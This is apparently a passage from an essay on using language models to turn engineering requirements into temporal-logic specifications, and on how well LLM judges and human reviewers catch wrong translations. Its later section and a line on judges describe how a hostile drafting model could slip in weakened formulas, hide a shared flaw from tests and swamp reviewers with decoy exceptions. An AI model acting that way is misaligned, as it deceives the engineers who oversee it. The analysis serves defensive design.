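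This bound assumes that the system produces the same sequence of drafts with and without the extra check, but the check's feedback changes the drafts. Using the bound also requires knowing f and m, which vary a lot between kinds of text. Xu and colleagues compared their judges with human annotations and found that the judge of individual statements missed 73% of the errors in undergraduate mathematics, but only 10% in olympiad-style problems. So although the system runs without reference answers, people still have to judge a sample of its translations to know how far to trust it.

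Even an unreliable judge can be useful. On a set of everyday reasoning problems, removing the judge of individual statements raised w from 10.7% to 28.0%, although another language model decided which formalizations counted as wrong. In one of these problems, a revision added the premise that somebody was human, which wasn't in the source, and the judge didn't flag it. Xu and colleagues say that their judge can miss premises that are plausible by common sense. General knowledge may therefore be a disadvantage for a judge, because it makes an invented premise seem implied by the text.

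### Facts that none of the checks contain

A round trip, a language-model judge, and tests that a model writes from the requirement all use only the requirement, texts derived from it, and what the models learned in training. These checks can't reveal a fact that is missing from all three sources.

In the satellite requirement, "immediately" means in the same control step. Suppose a translator writes a formula that requires the switch in the next step instead. The formula translates back to "in the next step", and translating that phrase produces the same formula. A judge would probably accept "in the next step" as a fair reading of "immediately", and tests that the model wrote would contain the same assumption. The engineers know which step they meant, but none of the checks uses that information.

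A fact can also be available to a model without affecting the result. A faithfulness check only tests whether the formula matches the sentence. If the sentence makes reverse thrust depend on turning wheels, a formula that does the same is faithful and should pass, even if the model has information about aquaplaning.

Using several judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to miss the same errors. Xu and colleagues used one judge to check individual statements and another to look for omitted claims. The second judge missed 92% of the unfaithful formalizations that the first had missed. This matters especially for proof-only AI, where people may not trust the translator. These experiments used ordinary mistakes and planted errors, but a hostile translator could look for a weakened formula that the judges are known to accept.

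### Independent models and recorded behaviour

Using different models, or records of how a system behaves, could add information. If six models each had a 20% chance of misreading a sentence, and their errors were independent, all six would misread it only about once in 16,000 cases.

But language models' errors aren't independent. In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked six models for a program that copies a file from one path to another in Ansible, a language for managing remote computers from a central one. The researchers wanted the remote computer to duplicate one of its own files. All six models instead copied the file from the central computer to the remote one, possibly because Ansible's copy command does this by default. A vote among the six would therefore have chosen a wrong program.

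A second model helps with errors that only the first one makes. More rules passed when Claude located the errors in GPT-5.2's round trips than when GPT-5.2 located them itself. Disagreement between models is a good reason for a person to look at a requirement, as with the AI Act's ban on sorting people by race. Agreement is weaker evidence, though models that agree can be right, as when three models mostly agreed on which references were faulty in the CLEVER audit.

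Written facts from outside the models can correct errors that the models share. Councilman and colleagues built a knowledge base of details that the models often got wrong, such as the name of a software package on each operating system. Their verifier uses this knowledge base to check programs against a formal request. On 21 tasks, the verifier accepted 83% of the correct programs and caught 92% of the incorrect ones. This is evidence against the middle claim, because the knowledge base is a bounded domain model and the verifier needs no general knowledge to use it.

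Running the code can also help check a formula. Liu and colleagues ran the Java code on automatically generated inputs, which exposed the formula that fails on `null`. But when the code and a formula disagree, either could be wrong. Their system therefore keeps the most plausible formula that passed and the most plausible one that failed, and asks the programmer about a case where they differ. With one fairly small model, the complete method raised the share of returned formulas that were correct from 75% to 91.6% on one set of tasks. In these experiments, though, a program that had the right answers stood in for the programmer.

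Records are most useful for checking claims about the environment. If a flight recorder shows an aircraft sliding along a runway with its wheels still, then `G(w ↔ m)` is false, whatever anyone wanted the aircraft to do. A requirement and every text derived from it can omit this kind of fact. But records only cover what has already happened, so before the first such landing they would have supported the false assumption.

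Records can't show what people want. The data from Warsaw show how late the reversers opened, but not whether the designers should have allowed that delay. Someone has to decide whether the recorded behaviour was acceptable before the case can test the requirement. Codeforces had already made that decision for its hacks, since it has a program for each problem to check whether an output is correct. Most engineering projects have no such program, so users of tools like TiCoder approve or reject individual examples.

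## Whether people can check a translation and supply the missing knowledge

A narrow system could draft each formula and leave the final judgement to an engineer who knows the satellite, the aircraft or the law. The system wouldn't need much knowledge of its own if the engineer could spot wrong drafts and supply whatever was missing. Bar-Hillel's post-editor had a similar job, but corrected ordinary prose. An engineer checking an LTL formula first has to work out what it permits, and experiments suggest that people are bad at this.

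### Reading a specification

Papers on temporal logic often claim that people can easily interpret its formulas. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined this claim in *STL*, whose title stands for both "signal temporal logic", a relative of LTL that can express measured quantities and time limits, and "surprisingly tricky logic". They reviewed 25 papers that made the claim and found that none had tested it on anyone except the papers' own authors. They then tested it on 62 adults.

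Each participant saw 30 maps from a game of capture the flag, each with a specification that limited the blue team's plans. To win, the blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home without being caught by the red players, who never move. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

For example, a specification might require the blue team to bring the flag home within 30 steps and to stay away from red players for the first 20:

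`F[0,30] flagHome ∧ G[0,20] ¬nearRed`

The numbers in brackets are the time limits. Many winning plans satisfy this formula, but so does a plan that runs into a red player at step 25. The formula is therefore too weak to guarantee a win.

On average, participants answered correctly 45% of the time. Half of the specifications guaranteed a win, so someone who approved every one without reading it would have averaged about 50%.

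Participants tended to err towards approval. They were right more often than wrong about specifications that guaranteed a win, but the reverse was true for those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan. A reviewer who does this will approve formulas that are too weak.

Neither translating the symbols into English nor arranging the conditions as a decision tree helped measurably, although participants preferred the English. People who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher. But the 13 who rated themselves familiar with the subject were just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

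The task is close to the one in Jackson's formula. The map is the domain knowledge K, the constraint on plans is the specification S, and winning is the requirement R. Participants had to judge whether K and S guarantee R. A program could have done this, because winning has an exact definition. Projects need human reviewers when R has no exact definition, and the lack of one is unlikely to make the judgment easier.

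*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) describes a later experiment meant to make people think harder. Each of 55 adults judged ten specifications as valid or invalid for a simpler game, in which an agent has to reach a target within 30 steps without coming too close to a red player. Two of the three groups also had to support each answer by drawing paths that the specification allowed. They drew three winning paths before calling it valid, or a losing path before calling it invalid.

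The groups that drew paths scored 66% and 67%, and the group that didn't scored 62%. These differences could be due to chance, even though the groups that drew paths spent about twice as long on the task. The overall score of 65% isn't clearly better than the earlier 45%, because participants now chose between two answers instead of three. In the group that received no feedback on its drawings, 34% of the paths broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy.

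One participant found a good way to look for violations: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." A model checker searches in roughly the same way, and this approach avoids the mistake of stopping at the first winning plan. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to find violations, or having a program find them. They also wonder whether lawyers or auditors, who look for loopholes professionally, would do better than formal methods experts.

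Most participants in both experiments were new to temporal logic and had a single session to learn it, so engineers who use it every day would presumably do better. But they also have to read longer specifications, for systems more complicated than a board game.

### How people misread LTL

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied people who had already learned LTL. The project began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a research talk, and neither the speaker nor the fairly knowledgeable audience noticed.

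Participants explained formulas in English, wrote formulas for English sentences, and judged whether a given run satisfied a formula. The first two result columns show the share of wrong answers. The last column, calculated from the published data, counts only the judgments that revealed a particular misconception, so the full error rate for that task may be somewhat higher.

| Group | Explaining a formula | Writing a formula | Judging a run |
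|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% | 12% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% | 3% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% | 14% |

Writing was the hardest task for every group, and judging a run was apparently the easiest. The formulas were short and were about simple things like coloured lights, so the errors had little to do with a lack of world knowledge.

A common mistake in both directions was to overlook the effect of G. The formula `red → X X X red` applies only to the first state of a run. It means that if the light is red at the start, it is red three steps later. Many people explained it as a rule about every moment. If a translator dropped the G from the satellite formula, the formula would require the navigation computer to switch to the star tracker only if the signal was already missing in the first state. A reviewer with this misconception would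 read the formula as if the G were there and approve it.

The formula `a U b` ("a until b") requires b to happen at some point, but many people also thought that a could continue forever. An engineer with this misconception might approve `alarm U response` as a translation of "the alarm sounds until somebody responds", without noticing that a run in which nobody ever responds violates the formula. A program that keeps the alarm sounding as intended might then be rejected because it can't guarantee that somebody will respond.

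### Judging examples

TiCoder takes a different approach, and asks people what a program should do in a particular case. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe the system, which works as follows:

1. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests from the user's request. Each test consists of an input and an expected output.
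2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
3. It shows the user one of the tests and asks whether the output is right.
4. It removes the programs that conflict with the user's answer, and can then ask about another test.

To choose a test, TiCoder gives each one a score. If p of the remaining programs pass the test and q fail it, the score is

min(p, q) / max(p, q)

The score is 1 if the programs split evenly, because either answer then removes half of them. It is 0 if they all agree.

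In one example, a user wants a function that recognizes two groups of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. TiCoder prompts the user to say whether the function should accept `aa_bb_cc`. Without reading a formula or any code, the user answers no because the string has three groups. TiCoder then removes from its list every program that accepts the string.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested this with 15 people, six from industry and nine from universities. Everyone did three short Python tasks, each with a different assistant. For every task, GPT-3.5 had produced four faulty programs, and the researchers added a correct one. Participants had to find the correct program, or report that there wasn't one.

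| What participants did | Correct | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed all five programs | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| First judged the outputs of two tests | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| First supplied the outputs of two tests | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The increase from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but the increase to 64% and the differences in time are not. Both versions of TiCoder significantly reduced participants' reported mental load.

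People were better at recognizing a correct output than at producing one. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. When a test showed 0 as the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6], everyone accepted it. When participants had to supply the answer, half wrote 3, because they looked for a gap inside the list and forgot that counting started at 0. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the test had shown it, which would be the same tendency to approve that Siu and colleagues found. In another task, though, both tests showed wrong outputs and everyone rejected them.

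The study probably overstates how well the method would work in daily use. The researchers selected tests that exposed at least one faulty program, and participants who answered correctly had only three or four programs left to review. The sample is small, and the programs came from an old model. The tasks are also about code, and a run of a satellite's software is harder to understand than a list of four numbers.

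Still, two other sources support the same conclusion. In the study by Greenman and colleagues, people made fewer identifiable mistakes about single runs than about whole formulas. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) reports that a tool showing examples of what a formula means helped the team find places where their formulas didn't match their intentions, even though they had backgrounds in logic. This is the team's impression of its own tool, not an experimental result.

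The tendency to approve persists when people judge runs. Siu and colleagues reanalysed Greenman's data and found that participants had more trouble with runs that violated a formula than with runs that satisfied it.

### Correcting a translation piece by piece

NL2SPEC, which LTLGuard and AeroReq2LTL used for comparison, shows the user its translation of each part of a sentence, which *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) calls a sub-translation. For example, it displays `¬(g0 ∧ g1)` for "do not hold at the same time". The user can change, delete or add a sub-translation, and the language model then regenerates the whole formula.

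Cosler and colleagues asked five experts for sentences that they expected to be difficult for a language model, and collected 36. With Codex, a 2022 model from OpenAI, the tool translated 16 of them (44.4%) correctly on its own. After up to three rounds of corrections, 31 (86.1%) were correct.

However, Cosler and colleagues report making these corrections themselves, presumably with the experts' formulas at hand. The result shows that a skilled user who already knows the intended meaning can usually repair a draft by changing a small part of it, but not that an ordinary user would notice the draft needs repair. The engineers who corrected 13 spacecraft formulas within ten minutes also seem to have known which formulas were wrong.

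One sentence in the collection is "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The tool wrote `G(a → X X b)`, which requires b exactly two steps later. Many readers would expect b to hold in both of the next two steps. The expert who wrote the sentence meant neither of these, but

`G(a → (b ∨ X b))`

which requires b either in the same step as a or in the one after it. No amount of general knowledge would have led a translator to this reading with any confidence, while the expert could correct it in a few seconds.

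To do so, though, the user has to write `b ∨ X b`, and people did worst at writing LTL in the study by Greenman and colleagues. Sub-translations make the pieces shorter, but the user still has to know the language. ARTEMIS avoids this by asking only whether the requirement allows a given run, but a program answered those questions in its test, so it isn't clear how well people would answer them.

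### Choosing between readings in English

A tool can also present the candidate formulas as English sentences and let the user choose the one they meant. For "every request is followed by a grant", it would offer three sentences, one placing the grant in the same step as the request, one in the next step and one in some later step.

This requires no knowledge of LTL, and the differences show engineers a choice they may not have noticed when they wrote "followed by". It might also weaken the tendency to approve. Siu and colleagues suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, rather than whether a particular one is, because a reviewer who has to choose can't simply say yes. They propose this as future research and didn't test it.

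In their experiment, English versions of the formulas worked no better than the symbols, which gives some reason for doubt. But those versions translated the formulas almost symbol by symbol, and participants had to consider everything a whole specification allowed. Comparing three short sentences that differ in a few words should be easier.

English descriptions can also hide differences between formulas, as with the two Java formulas that had the same description but treated `null` differently. A careful tool would therefore use a fixed program to generate an example run from each formula, such as "request in step 1, grant in step 3", and show it beside the English sentence. If the sentence is misleading, the engineer could then notice by reading the run.

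### The case that nobody shows

All of these methods depend on a person or a tool finding the right case to ask about. TiCoder selects cases on which its candidates differ. If every candidate contains the same mistake, they all give the same result on the cases that would expose it, so those tests score 0 and go to the bottom of the list.

This can happen with the requirement that allows manual override except during EMCON and HERO conditions. If all the candidates leave out the exception, as the models' formulas typically did, they all allow a run in which somebody takes manual control while HERO is active. An engineer who saw this run would reject it immediately, because HERO is about radio waves setting off explosives. But the tool might not display it, because every candidate allows it.

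Fakhoury and colleagues' larger test gives an idea of how often shared mistakes set a limit. A program answered TiCoder's questions by consulting the correct solution, so the answers were always right. On one set of 427 Python tasks, the share that an older version of GPT-4 solved rose from 67% to 82% after one yes-or-no question, and to 84% after five. For about 13% of the tasks, none of the model's 100 candidate programs was correct. TiCoder only chooses among the candidates, so more questions couldn't have produced a correct program for those tasks.

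A tool could expose some shared mistakes by altering the formulas itself. It might reverse an "if", drop a condition or add one, and then look for a run on which the altered formula and the original differ. Reversing the "if" in the override formula would produce a run like the one with HERO. The altered outputs in Lahiri's completeness score are based on the same idea, but here a person would judge the result. The method can find only the kinds of mistakes its designers thought of, but a few kinds (a missing condition, a reversed implication, wrong timing) account for many of the errors researchers have found.

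Checking a run of the software doesn't help if the missing fact has no symbol. In the simplified thrust reverser example, the specification links reverse thrust to the wheel pulses, so a run might show the pulses off and reverse thrust unavailable. An engineer would probably approve it, since this is the correct behaviour in flight. But the same run also describes an aircraft that is sliding along a wet runway and can't brake properly. The engineer could distinguish the two cases only if the run showed whether the aircraft was on the runway, and somebody would first have to add that to the formal description. The mice and the car's air conditioner are even less likely to appear in a run, because no one writing the specification would have had a reason to give them a symbol.

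In the theory of learning from questions, a program usually tries to identify a specification by asking a teacher whether a certain run is acceptable (a membership question) or whether its current guess is the specification the teacher has in mind (an equivalence question). A correct answer to an equivalence question would reveal any omission, but people can't answer it reliably. They would have to understand everything the formula permits, which participants in the capture-the-flag experiment failed to do, and compare it with an intention they may never have fully worked out.

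*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a system for users who know how a system should behave but can't write temporal logic. They label runs as acceptable or not, and answer questions in English when they can. These answers matter because a label alone doesn't show why a run is unacceptable. If an engineer rejects the override run and adds "never during HERO, because of the explosives", the tool gains information about a whole class of runs, and may also gain information about a hazard missing from the requirement. But someone still has to show the engineer a run that prompts the remark, and the method assumes the user knows the intended behaviour.

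People can think of missing cases without a prompt, and experienced safety engineers do so as part of their job, but the evidence from the game isn't encouraging about everyone else. Some participants had to find a losing path before rejecting a specification, which meant looking for a case that nobody had shown them. Although the map was small and the rules were fixed, they did no better than people who hadn't been asked to look.

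### Reviewing at scale

A full aerospace system could realistically have a thousand requirements. If each needed 11 questions, the most ARTEMIS ever asked, and each answer took half a minute, one engineer would need about 92 hours, or a little over two working weeks. Projects of this kind take years, so their schedules have room for this work.

The quality of the reviewer's answers is a bigger concern. Suppose that 50 of the thousand formulas are wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes, leaving ten. Now suppose that a better translator gets only five wrong. After approving hundreds of formulas in a row, the reviewer starts to expect the next one to be right and catches only two of the five. The specification is much better, with three mistakes instead of ten, but the review has removed only two mistakes instead of 40. Siu and colleagues note that real users will have some expectation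 of how often a system's specifications are valid, and that nobody knows how this expectation would interact with the tendency to approve.

Lahiri argues that AI produces code faster than people can review it, and that many developers now accept it with little or no inspection. If each function that AI agents write every day came with a specification that needed approval, the specifications would pile up just as the code does.

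Lahiri therefore wants tools to rank specifications by how many bugs they are likely to prevent, so that people look at the important ones first. People can also save effort by reviewing fewer but more general statements, such as class invariants. A class invariant is a property that every operation on a data structure has to preserve, for example that a list stays sorted. Lahiri writes that one well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for single functions. Each judgement is then more valuable, but a mistake also does more harm, just as a wrong dictionary entry affects every requirement containing the phrase it defines. He regards choosing what to ask people about as an unsolved problem.

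### When the drafter may be unreliable

The discussion so far has assumed that the translator's mistakes are unintentional. But the case for proof-only AI is about systems that people can't trust, and a general model that drafts specifications might be one of them. If it is, the people who approve its specifications also have to catch wrong formulas designed to look right.

None of these experiments directly tested whether reviewers notice when someone deliberately weakens a correct specification slightly. The nearest evidence is discouraging, and it comes from two cases in which nobody was trying to deceive the reviewers. More often than not, people wrongly approved the specifications in Siu's experiment that were too weak to rule out a loss. Expert reviewers gave their highest rating to the specification for the common elements of two lists, even though an empty list satisfies it.

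Asking users about examples is safer than asking them about formulas, but only if the drafter doesn't control the examples. In TiCoder, the same language model writes the programs and the tests. A hostile model could put the same weakness into every program and write no test that exposes it. The user would then answer sensible questions correctly and still approve a program with the weakness.

For LTL, a solver can find a run on which two formulas differ, so the model doesn't have to write the questions. A simple program could also generate the candidate formulas, by applying the 40 combinations of Dwyer and colleagues' eight patterns and five scopes to the symbols in a requirement. If each answer eliminated half of the remaining candidates, six questions would be enough to choose one. Real requirements need more variants, particularly for timing, and suitable runs may not split the candidates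 so evenly. But if a requirement fits a pattern, this design would let an engineer check its structure without trusting any language model.

Before looking at the draft, engineers can also write down a few example runs that the specification must allow and a few that it must forbid, based on the requirement and on past accidents. The reviewer would then have examples that the drafter hasn't influenced. People make mistakes when they produce answers themselves, as half of the participants did with the missing number, so colleagues should check these examples too.

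An untrusted general model could still suggest exceptions for engineers to judge. But a hostile model could leave out an important exception and suggest so many others that people stop looking for more.

### Where the knowledge ends up

Human checking is a good answer to the middle claim, that the knowledge has to be inside the translating system. The expert who meant `b ∨ X b` supplied a fact that the translator lacked, and TiCoder's users did the same by answering yes or no. Some of this knowledge could never be inside the translator, because it is about what one person wants. But human checking works only as well as the questions people are asked. If an engineer approves a formula without seeing what it allows, the engineer's knowledge doesn't reach the specification.

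For the strong claim, human checking mostly moves the need for general knowledge from the machine to the person. An engineer who rejects the override run uses knowledge of radio waves and explosives that the project's dictionary may not contain. If reviewers need such knowledge in case after case and can't write it down in advance, then the translation does depend on general knowledge, and the narrow system works because a person supplies it.

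Proof-only AI is meant to avoid relying on a powerful general machine, but it can rely on people, so this arrangement may be acceptable. The narrow system can show an engineer every way in which its candidate formulas differ, and the engineer can judge those differences. But someone also has to think of the wet runway before the aircraft lands on it. The narrow system has no knowledge from which to suggest it, and the engineer may not think of it.
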